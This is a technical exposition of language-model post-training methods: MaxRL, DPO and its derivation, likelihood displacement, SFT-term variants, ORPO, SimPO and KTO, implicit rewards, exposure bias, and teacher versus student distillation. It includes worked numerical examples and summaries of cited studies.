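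The two theoretical papers disagree about whether $\log p$ is a better objective. Tajwar and colleagues call it the principled one, and describe reinforcement learning as a workaround for not being able to differentiate through sampling. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any increasing function of $p$ to $p$ itself. They point out that $\log p$ isn't really a likelihood when several answers are correct. They also point out that, for a sufficiently flexible model, the best policies under all of these objectives are those that put all their probability on correct answers.

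The choice of objective matters before training gets that far. Suppose the same amount of training could raise the success probability from 0.01 to 0.02 on a hard question or from 0.5 to 0.6 on an easier one. Training on the easier question gives the larger gain in average reward (0.10 against 0.01), but training on the hard one gives the larger gain in the logarithm of the success probability (0.69 against 0.18).

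Tajwar and colleagues' experiments support using the logarithm, at least for modest models and rewards of 0 or 1. They first trained an image classifier, where the likelihood can be maximised exactly. REINFORCE made almost no progress when it started from a low success rate, while MaxRL came close to ordinary cross-entropy training when it had enough samples. They then trained a transformer of about 3 million parameters on a million mazes. MaxRL did better with 4 samples per maze than RLOO, a form of REINFORCE with a baseline, did with 128.

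On school mathematics problems, a 360-million-parameter model trained with GRPO or RLOO peaked after about 10 passes through the data. MaxRL improved more slowly at first but overtook both at around 30 passes. For Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on about 50,000 mathematical problems, MaxRL matched or exceeded GRPO's accuracy on four benchmarks. It also needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples to find a correct answer when a perfect checker was available.

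A demonstration always gives SFT a correct response to learn from, an advantage that changing the reinforcement learning objective can't reproduce. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the positive signal in reinforcement learning as gated by the success probability, and SFT as setting that probability to one by hand. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, 16 samples contain a correct response only 1.6% of the time. MaxRL makes no update in the other 98.4% of cases, however much weight its objective gives to hard problems.

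### What negative coefficients add

SFT lowers the probability of a wrong answer only by raising the probability of other outputs. Reweighting the tokens doesn't change this. Li, He and colleagues show that a weight of zero or more can change the size of the push towards the demonstrated token but can't reverse it. A negative coefficient lets the developer directly lower the probability of a particular response.

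In the two-armed machine, every failure comes from the left arm, so the failures show which arm is worse, but SFT on filtered data discards them. With a baseline of 0.75, the policy gradient gives each success a coefficient of 0.25 and each failure −0.75. Left pulls succeed half the time, so their average coefficient is −0.25, and the policy learns to avoid the left arm.

When the model trains on fresh samples, the expected update is the same with or without a baseline, so these negative coefficients mainly reduce noise. Their effect also shrinks as the answer they penalise becomes less likely. In the three-answer example, C has a probability of 0.4, and a coefficient of −1 on each sample of C pushes its logit down by an average of $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$. Once C's probability has fallen to 0.01, the model rarely samples it, and the average push is only 0.0099.

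A fixed dataset removes this limit. If C makes up 40% of the dataset, training still samples it 40% of the time after the model has stopped writing it. The average push on its logit grows from 0.24 at the start to 0.396 when its probability has fallen to 0.01. The loss has no minimum, because the logarithm of C's probability can fall without bound. The softmax passes the lost probability to the other answers in proportion to their current probabilities, whether or not they are correct. In a real network, the repeated updates also change parameters that good responses depend on.

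*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) warns that negative examples can cause catastrophic failure in such training. Removing them leaves a reward-weighted form of SFT, whose objective has an upper limit. But this objective also favours staying near the distribution that produced the data, which limits how much the model can improve without new samples.

One less drastic way to control the push is to multiply a negative coefficient by the ratio of the response's current probability to its probability when the data were written, so that the coefficient approaches zero as the response becomes less likely. PPO's clipping does something similar for each token. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a negative advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has fallen by more than 20%, and a new batch of samples then determines whether the probability should fall further.

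## Preference losses as paired supervised updates

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on a fixed set of response pairs and gives the rejected response in each pair a negative coefficient. If that coefficient were constant, training would keep lowering the rejected response's probability with no natural stopping point. DPO multiplies each update by a weight that shrinks as the model learns to favour the preferred response, which makes training much more stable. The negative coefficient still has effects that no positive weights could produce.

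### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, with the choice made by a person or another model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues note in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. They also carry less information, because the label is purely relative and the chosen response may itself be bad.

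The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects such choices to rewards. It assumes that each response has a reward $r(x,y)$ and that raters choose with probability

$$P(y^+ \text{ beats } y^-) = \frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)} + e^{r(x,y^-)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big),$$

with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ as before. With equal rewards, each response wins half the time. A reward difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

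A developer who trains a separate reward model, as in InstructGPT, minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$ over the pairs. This is also maximum likelihood, but applied to the raters' choices instead of to text.

### From a penalised reward to the DPO loss

The reinforcement learning stage then looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

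This problem has an exact solution. Define a policy that multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Substituting $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$ into the objective turns it into

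$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The policy appears only in the second term, which is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

In the three-answer example, where A and B are correct and C is wrong, $\beta \log Z$ is 0.788 when $\beta = 0.5$.

| Answer | Reward | Start | Optimum | $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.764 | 0.212 |
| B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.153 | 0.212 |
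| C | 0 | 0.4 | 0.083 | −0.788 |

A remains five times as probable as B because they have the same reward. Adding 0.788 to each entry in the last column recovers the rewards of 1, 1 and 0.

For a language model, nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that they didn't need it. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the model in training gives the DPO loss:

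$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} \right).$$

The quantity $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ is the implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that this form can express any preferences that a separate reward model could. For any reward function, some policy has an equivalent implicit reward, which differs from that function only by an amount that depends on the prompt.

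DPO therefore has the same optimum as the two-stage procedure if the pairs determine the reward of every response, but real datasets compare only a few responses per prompt. Rafailov and colleagues recommend sampling both responses in each pair from the reference model. For pairs from other sources, they first run SFT on the chosen responses and use the resulting model as the reference.

### Two SFT steps with opposite signs

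Differentiating the loss gives the direction in which DPO moves the parameters:

$$\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^-) - \hat r(x,y^+)\big) \Big[ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) \Big].$$

The brackets contain an SFT step on the chosen response and an SFT step on the rejected response with its sign reversed. In the general update, the weight $w_t$ is the same positive number for every token of the chosen response and the corresponding negative number for every token of the rejected response. The factor in front of the brackets depends on how well the model already separates the pair. The table shows this factor for $\beta = 0.1$, where a log ratio of +1 means that the response has become $e \approx 2.7$ times as probable as under the reference model.

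| Log ratio, chosen | Log ratio, rejected | Scale of both steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.050 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.045 |
| +10 | −10 | 0.012 |
| −10 | −30 | 0.012 |
| −10 | +10 | 0.088 |

The scale starts at half of $\beta$, falls slowly as the gap grows and approaches $\beta$ if the model orders the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

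The response mask applies to both responses, since each log-probability is a sum over response tokens only. Leaving the prompt unmasked would not change the loss, because the prompt's log-probability would appear once with each sign and cancel. For the same reason, if both responses begin with the same words, DPO gives those words no net update. Tool outputs usually differ between the two transcripts, so they don't cancel and still need a mask.

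### Only the gap counts

In the table, a pair with log ratios of +10 and −10 has the same scale and loss as one with −10 and −30. In the second pair, the chosen response has become about 22,000 times less probable, but the loss is no higher because the rejected response's probability has fallen even further.

In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) give a minimal example with three possible responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, whose reference probabilities are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The dataset contains one pair, in which $a$ beats $b$. The DPO loss is then $\log(1 + (\pi(b)/\pi(a))^\beta)$, which is lowest when $\pi(b) = 0$, for any positive $\pi(a)$. Because the loss doesn't include $\pi(c)$, a model that answers $a$ half the time and $c$ the other half reaches the minimum, although $c$ is the worst response. PPO would sample $c$ during training, score it with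 the reward model and count it in the KL penalty, whereas DPO never samples from the model.

The problem disappears when there are only two possible outputs, because probability taken from one must go to the other. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026) tested such a case by training GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. The correct label was the chosen response and the wrong label was the rejected one. Accuracy was 89.87% with SFT, 89.46% with DPO and 90.05% with SFT followed by DPO, from one run each. Similar results are expected because the two losses differ only by the factor $\beta$. For two labels, the SFT loss is $-\log \sigma(z^+ - z^-)$, where $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the logits of the correct and wrong labels. The paper's DPO loss, which leaves out the reference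 model, is $-\log \sigma(\beta(z^+ - z^-))$.

However, a third option isn't enough to make the chosen response lose probability. When both responses are single tokens, an SFT step lowers the logit of every other token in proportion to that token's probability. In DPO, the two steps' effects on the remaining tokens cancel, so only the chosen token's logit rises and only the rejected token's logit falls. If logits could move independently, the chosen token would therefore always gain probability.

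In a network, the logits can't move independently, because the last layer computes them all from a shared internal vector. In a toy network, one component of this vector might measure how negative the answer is, with weights of −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". Training with DPO to prefer "No" over "Never" then moves this component in the direction $1 - 2 = -1$, towards a less negative answer.

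| Fall in the component | "No" | "Never" | "Yes" | "No" relative to "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 23 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.004 | 0.76 | 63 |

The ratio that DPO optimises improves at every step, while the model changes its answer from "No" to "Yes".

### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found this pattern in real models. They call it likelihood displacement when the probability of preferred responses falls while the preference loss improves. Several groups had already seen it and attributed it to limited model capacity, long responses, multiple training examples or the earlier SFT stage. Razin and colleagues therefore removed most of these complications. In their experiment, the model had to agree or disagree with a statement in a single token. After one epoch of SFT on the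 preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of chosen token | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | none notable |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
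| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none notable |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the probability went mainly to harmless variants of the chosen word, such as "yes" without a capital. When they had similar meanings, some of it went to words that meant the opposite. The effect also appeared without the SFT stage, and with a different preference loss.

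In their theory, the difference comes from the geometry of the token vectors, as in the toy network. Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" removes most of what the two words share, including the negation, and the remaining vector can point towards "Yes".

The consequences are more serious when a developer uses DPO for safety training. Razin and colleagues took Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests, and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt. The researchers marked refusals as preferred over non-refusals and used a separate reward model to break ties. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on test prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so DPO was training the model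 to prefer one refusal over another. Each model was trained on its own responses, so generating the pairs with the starting model does not prevent this failure.

To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the model's internal vectors over the positions of the chosen response, and $H^-$ the same sum for the rejected response. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

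$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2.$$

The score is high when the model represents the two responses alike. Its derivation treats the internal vectors as freely trainable and sets several coefficients to one, so the researchers tested its accuracy by dividing a public preference dataset into subsets by score and training on each separately. Chosen responses lost more probability in subsets with higher scores, and gained probability in those with the lowest. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, didn't predict the effect.

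Training only on the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop in refusals. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well. Adding an SFT loss on the chosen responses also prevented the drop, but filtering raised refusal rates further. However, filtering discards at least 85% of the data, which may leave too little for a developer with few pairs. Filtering may also be unnecessary outside safety training. DPO usually improves general instruction-following, and Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often harmless there.

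### Adding an SFT term

Adding an SFT term makes the chosen response's coefficient larger than the rejected one's. In the toy network, "No" can reach a probability of at most 0.85, so the SFT term would start pulling the component back as soon as DPO moved it. In the example with three responses, the SFT term rules out the solution that answers $c$.

Liu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to add it. Their starting point is that a finite dataset is compatible with many reward functions, and that a policy can score well under one of them by choosing responses the data says little about. They therefore look for the policy that does best against an unfavourable reward function:

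$$\max_\pi \min_r \Big\{ \eta \Big( \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \Big) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(r) \Big\}.$$

The preference loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ keeps $r$ consistent with the data. Subject to that, the minimisation makes the policy's reward relative to a baseline policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$ as low as possible. With $N$ pairs, the solution falls short of any policy the data covers well by order $1/\sqrt{N}$.

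The next step swaps the maximum and the minimum. The best policy for a fixed $r$ is then the closed-form optimum, which earns $\beta \log Z$. Writing $r$ as an implicit reward cancels $Z$ once more and leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) - \eta \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)].$$

The second term is an SFT loss on responses from the baseline policy. Liu and colleagues used the chosen responses in their experiments, with $\eta = 0.005$. By this formula, the chosen response's coefficient starts only 1% larger than the rejected response's. The DPO part shrinks as the model learns the pair but the SFT part doesn't, and the two parts become equal at an implicit reward gap of about 5.3.

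The term kept the chosen responses much more probable, but its effect on quality was modest. In two 7-billion-parameter model families, models trained with the term won 56% and 54% of comparisons against plain DPO models, with GPT-4 as the judge. Each figure rests on 150 examples, so either could be due to chance. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 21.15% to 23.28% in one family and from 15.36% to 15.51% in the other.

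The theory depends on the swap, which requires the set of candidate reward functions to be convex or to behave as if it were. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, point out that neural networks don't meet this condition, and prove that the guarantee can fail without it. Their example includes a prompt with one safe response, which has reward ½, and two rare ones. One rare response has reward 1 and the other has reward 0, and two candidate reward functions disagree about which is which. With $n$ pairs, the reference model gives each rare response a probability of $1/(2n)$, so there is at least a 6% chance that neither appears in the data.

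When that happens, the data can't separate the two reward functions. The SFT term can't either, because both resulting policies give the same probability to every response in the data. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.05$, if the learner picks the wrong reward function, the model gives the worthless response about 96% of the time. Always giving the safe response would have avoided this. More data doesn't help in this example, because the rare responses become rarer as $n$ grows.

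Huang and colleagues state the result for an SFT term that imitates samples from the reference model, whereas Liu and colleagues trained on chosen responses. The two policies would still tie under that change, because they also agree on every chosen response. The example means that Liu and colleagues' guarantee doesn't extend to language models, but it is an artificial worst case and doesn't show that an SFT term is useless in practice.

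Huang and colleagues propose a stronger penalty instead. The KL penalty grows with the logarithm of the ratio between a response's new and old probabilities, so a thousandfold rise counts as 6.9. The $\chi^2$ divergence grows with the ratio itself, so the same rise counts as 1,000. Adding it to the KL penalty changes one line of DPO, and their guarantee for the new method doesn't require convexity.

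### Weakening the push on rejected responses

*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated the chosen and rejected halves of the update and measured whether each moved the model towards the answers it would give at the end of training. On new prompts from the training distribution, the chosen half accounted for nearly all of this movement. On prompts from a different dataset about helpfulness, the chosen half at first moved the model towards its final answers and the rejected half moved it away, but later the two reversed. Wang and colleagues suggest that the rejected half restrains the model at first and later helps it generalise. The measure does not show whether the final answers were better than the earlier ones.

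A rejected response is rarely wrong throughout. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) gives each rejected token its own weight between 0 and 1, whereas ordinary DPO in effect gives every token a weight of 1. Before training, the method computes the gradient for each rejected token and compares it with the gradients for chosen responses. If raising the rejected token's probability would move the parameters in much the same direction as learning the chosen responses, the token gets a low weight. A correct calculation inside a wrong solution should therefore lose less probability than the error.

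After training on about 209,000 pairs, the SFT version of Olmo 3 7B scored an average of 0.97 points higher with the new method than with DPO across 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, code and question answering. Lowering $\beta$, which weakens the tie to the reference model, made DPO's results sharply worse, while the new method's results kept improving.

Their formula for the weights never gives values outside the range from 0.27 to 0.73, so it also weakens the whole push against rejected responses. That has much the same effect as an SFT term. If every rejected token had a weight of $w$, the update would be proportional to

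$$\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^+) - w\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^-) = w \big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^+) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^-)\big] + (1-w)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^+),$$

which is a smaller DPO step plus an SFT step on the chosen response.

### Doing without the reference model, or without pairs

The reference model also affects how long DPO trains on a pair. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) consider a pair in which the reference model makes the rejected response $e^3 \approx 20$ times as probable as the chosen one. Suppose training has reduced this ratio to $e^1 \approx 2.7$. With $\beta = 1$, the factor $\sigma$ in the DPO gradient has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12, although the rejected response is still more probable under the model being trained. Without a reference model, the factor would be 0.73.

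Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction, and they remedy it by treating the reference model as neutral whenever it favours the rejected response. This improved on DPO by an average of 41.2% in relative terms on two instruction-following benchmarks. DPO's original behaviour was correct under its derivation, because a policy with a KL penalty should remain close to the reference model where the reward difference is small, but the gain suggests that the penalised objective isn't quite what users want. A reference model may also favour the rejected response only because it is shorter, since every extra token lowers a response's probability.

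Other preference losses differ from DPO in which of its parts they keep.

| Method | Reference model | Needs pairs | SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | yes | yes | no |
| DPO with SFT term | yes | yes | yes |
| ORPO | no | yes | yes |
| SimPO | no | yes | no |
| KTO | yes | no | no |

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) adds a preference term to the SFT loss that compares the odds of the two responses. A developer can therefore train a base model in one stage, without keeping a frozen copy in memory. The SFT term also gives some protection against displacement.

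SimPO (simple preference optimisation) compares the two responses' average log-probability per token and requires the chosen response's average to exceed the rejected one's by a set margin. Dividing by length keeps long responses from scoring lower just because they are long, but the prompt and any shared opening no longer cancel when the responses differ in length. A mistake in the prompt mask would therefore change what the model learns, unlike in DPO. The loss has no term that keeps the model near its starting point, so the developer has to rely on a small learning rate and a short run.

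KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) needs only a label of good or bad for each response, which a product can collect from a thumbs-up button. It raises the implicit reward of good responses and lowers that of bad ones, relative to a baseline. Each response's weight in the update shrinks when its implicit reward is far from that baseline. A rejected response isn't paired with a preferred response to the same prompt, so the data alone doesn't indicate what should replace it.

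Razin and colleagues' theory extends to SimPO, but they leave ORPO and KTO to future work, so it is less clear how prone those two are to displacement.

### Do SFT and DPO learn the same implicit reward?

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, claim a deeper connection, that SFT is a special case of learning an implicit reward, "same as DPO". They begin with an imitation problem. Written for whole responses, it is to choose the policy that minimises

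$$D_f(\pi \,\|\, q) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $q$ is the demonstrators' distribution and $D_f$ is an $f$-divergence, a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are. Each member of the family comes from a convex function $f$, which has a conjugate $f^*(t) = \max_u \{ut - f(u)\}$. The conjugate allows the problem to be rewritten with a reward function $r$:

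$$-\min_r \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[f^*(-r)] + \max_\pi \big( \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \big) \Big\}.$$

DPO solves the inner maximization, whose value is $\beta \log Z$. Wang and colleagues then choose total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities, and set $f^*(t) = t$. The expression becomes the maximum over $r$ of $\mathbb{E}_q[r] - \beta \log Z$. Substituting $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$ cancels the $\beta \log Z$ terms and leaves $\beta\, \mathbb{E}_q[\log \pi - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}]$. The reference term is constant, so maximizing this expression is equivalent to maximizing the SFT objective.

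The derivation doesn't hold for total variation as it stands. For this divergence, $f(u) = \frac12 |u - 1|$, and the conjugate is $f^*(t) = t$ only when $t$ is between −½ and ½. Above ½ the conjugate is infinite, so the reward must stay between −½ and ½. The proof begins with a restriction of this kind but drops it before reaching the final objective, and the paper's list of conjugates gives $f^*(t) = t$ without stating the range.

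A small example shows how much the restriction matters. Suppose that the demonstrators always answer "Paris", and that the reference model gives "Paris" and "Lyon" 0.5 each. With $\beta = 1$, the total-variation problem is to minimise $(1 - p) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $p$ is the probability of "Paris". The solution is $p = \sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, because raising $p$ further would increase the KL term by more than it reduces $1 - p$. SFT instead keeps moving $p$ towards 1.

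The algebra does work if the divergence is described differently. If $f^*(t) = t$ held for every $t$, the corresponding divergence would be zero for identical distributions and infinite for all others. The policy would then have to match the demonstrators' distribution exactly, which is the optimum of SFT. This would also explain why the KL penalty vanishes from the result, since the penalty can't affect the choice of policy when only one is allowed.

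Even with this correction, "same as DPO" overstates the similarity. Rafailov and colleagues showed that every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, so any training method moves between such optima, even one that changes the weights at random. Methods differ in which reward they learn, and SFT and DPO learn different rewards from similar evidence. Suppose the reference model again gives "Paris" and "Lyon" a probability of 0.5 each. If the answer is "Paris" in 70% of demonstrations, SFT's optimum gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.3. If raters instead prefer "Paris" in 70% of comparisons, the reward difference under the Bradley–Terry model is $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's optimum then makes "Paris" about $e^{8.5}$ times as probable as "Lyon", which leaves "Lyon" with a probability of about 0.0002.

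A developer can still use the implicit reward to measure how well a model that has only been through SFT agrees with human preferences. Wang and colleagues did this during SFT and found that models whose implicit rewards agreed better with annotated pairs also did better on AlpacaEval 2.

### A lower learning rate before DPO

Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT needs some other restraint because it lacks a KL penalty, and they suggest a lower learning rate. This suggestion doesn't follow from the derivation, because a lower learning rate limits how far the model moves in a given number of steps but doesn't change the optimum. The experiment is worth considering separately.

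They ran SFT on 200,000 conversations and then DPO on a standard preference dataset. The usual SFT learning rate was $2 \times 10^{-5}$, and the lower rates were $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for Llama-3-8B and $1 \times 10^{-6}$ for Mistral-7B. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | SFT, usual rate | SFT, lower rate | Then DPO, usual rate | Then DPO, lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
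| Llama-3-8B | 5.8 | 6.3 | 17.3 | 19.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 6.7 | 15.6 | 21.5 |

The lower learning rate made little difference after SFT but helped more after DPO. It also raised Llama's score with SimPO from 23.5 to 28.5. Mistral with SimPO was an exception on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, where its score fell from 22.6 to 14.9. The models with the usual rate were public checkpoints from another team, so differences in training code may account for part of the gap. Trying a lower SFT learning rate takes little extra work and seems sensible for a developer who plans to run DPO afterwards.

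Wang and colleagues also tried to train on both losses at once, which should work well if SFT and DPO optimize the same reward. Every setting they tried gave poor results. When they alternated SFT and DPO, each return to SFT undid most of DPO's gains. The adjusted win rate fell from 11.9% to 4.8% after one switch and from 13.3% to 5.1% after the next. They conclude that the two objectives conflict in this setting. Liu and colleagues' SFT term avoided the conflict, probably because it was small and used the chosen responses from the same pairs, so both losses raised the probability of the same text.

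## Learning from a teacher and from the model's own text

SFT and DPO usually train on text from a fixed dataset, and SFT's target at each position is the one token that appears there. A developer can change the source of the text and the target independently. A stronger model, the teacher, can write the text, or it can supply probabilities for text that the student, the model being trained, has written.

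| | Match the token in the text | Match the teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher writes the text | SFT on synthetic data | Classical distillation |
| Student writes the text | Rejection sampling | On-policy distillation |

SFT on synthetic data uses a teacher's responses in the same way as human demonstrations, as in the SFT stage of Olmo 3. Classical distillation also uses the probabilities the teacher assigned to the other tokens it could have written. Rejection sampling needs no teacher, but it discards the model's own responses that fail a check. On-policy distillation can keep all of the model's responses because the teacher scores every token.

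Text is on-policy only if the current student generated it. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, point out that a student's responses become stale as it trains. The teacher can score them again, but this updates only the targets, and the text still comes from an earlier version of the student.

### Teacher forcing and compounding errors

During SFT, the model predicts each token from the demonstration's earlier tokens, even where it would have written something else. This is called teacher forcing, and the "teacher" is the dataset. When it generates text, the model predicts from its own earlier tokens instead, so one early mistake can lead it into text unlike anything in the training data. Researchers call this mismatch between training and generation exposure bias.

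The classic argument that it matters comes from imitation learning. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, considered a learner that acts for $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Suppose that in the states the expert visits, the learner departs from the expert's action with average probability $\varepsilon$. If $J$ is the expected total cost, then

$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2 \varepsilon.$$

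The two factors of $T$ arise because the learner has $T$ chances to leave the expert's path and, once off it, may do as badly as possible at every remaining step.

Some tasks really do show this growth. Suppose that the correct output always repeats the previous one, and that the learner slips with probability $\varepsilon$. After a slip it copies the wrong value until a second slip happens to correct it. The expected number of mistakes is

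$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1 - (1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac12,$$

a formula that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) quote in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, it gives 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps and 284 in 1,000. If slips had no lasting effect, there would be 0.1 and 1.

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger as a remedy. The learner acts, and the expert is then asked what it would have done in each state the learner reached. The learner trains on these answers together with all the earlier data, and the process repeats. The extra penalty from the learner's mistakes is then at most about $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error in the learner's own states and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the penalty if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within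 a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra penalty grows only in proportion to $T$. If a mistake is irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears.

### Can language models recover?

$T^2\varepsilon$ is a worst case. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) applies the same analysis to text generation and puts the extra error between $T\varepsilon$ and $T^2\varepsilon$. The analysis also counts every departure from the expert as a possible mistake, although a model that writes "The capital of France is Paris" where the demonstrator wrote "Paris" is equally correct. A large model's pretraining text also includes examples of people correcting themselves. If the model can detect a wrong intermediate result and go back, it uses more tokens but can still reach the right answer.

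*Generalization in Generation* (2019) argues that exposure bias is a failure to generalise, where generalisation is measured by something other than likelihood. On this view, the model's own text is not a special kind of input, and a model that generalised well enough would handle it.

The SFT loss also limits the damage. For a reward between 0 and 1, the average rewards of demonstrators and model differ by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$ by Pinsker's inequality, where KL is the forward divergence for whole responses. If each of 1,000 tokens contributes 0.0001, the total is 0.1 and the difference is at most about 0.22. For a fixed divergence per token, this limit grows with the square root of the length. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (2026) cites a guarantee for this kind of training that doesn't worsen with length, but it requires some model in the class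 to match the demonstrators exactly, which no real student does.

Experiments suggest that even a strong model only partly recovers from a bad start. Song and Zheng cite a study of mathematical reasoning in which a fixed teacher continued solutions begun by a student. The longer the student's part, the less often the teacher reached the right answer.

Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, measured the effect of the text's source more directly. They distilled Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters into one of 0.6 billion, with the same loss and number of steps, and varied only whether the teacher or the student wrote the text. When training covered up to 4,096 tokens of each response, accuracy on mathematics was 3.55 points higher with the student's text. The gain averaged 1.80 points across this setting and one that trained on only the first 128 tokens,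 which implies almost no gain in the shorter setting. Compounding errors would produce a larger gain on longer text, but a few points over thousands of tokens is far from quadratic growth.

### Hard and soft targets

A one-hot target is also called a hard target, and a teacher's full distribution is called a soft target. The first two rows below give example probabilities for a vocabulary of three tokens. The other rows show the push on each logit, which is the target probability minus the student's probability.

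| | Paris | The | It |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Teacher's probability | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Push if the teacher writes "Paris" | +0.50 | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| Push if the teacher writes "The" | −0.50 | +0.70 | −0.20 |
| Push if the teacher writes "It" | −0.50 | −0.30 | +0.80 |
| Push with the soft target | +0.20 | −0.05 | −0.15 |

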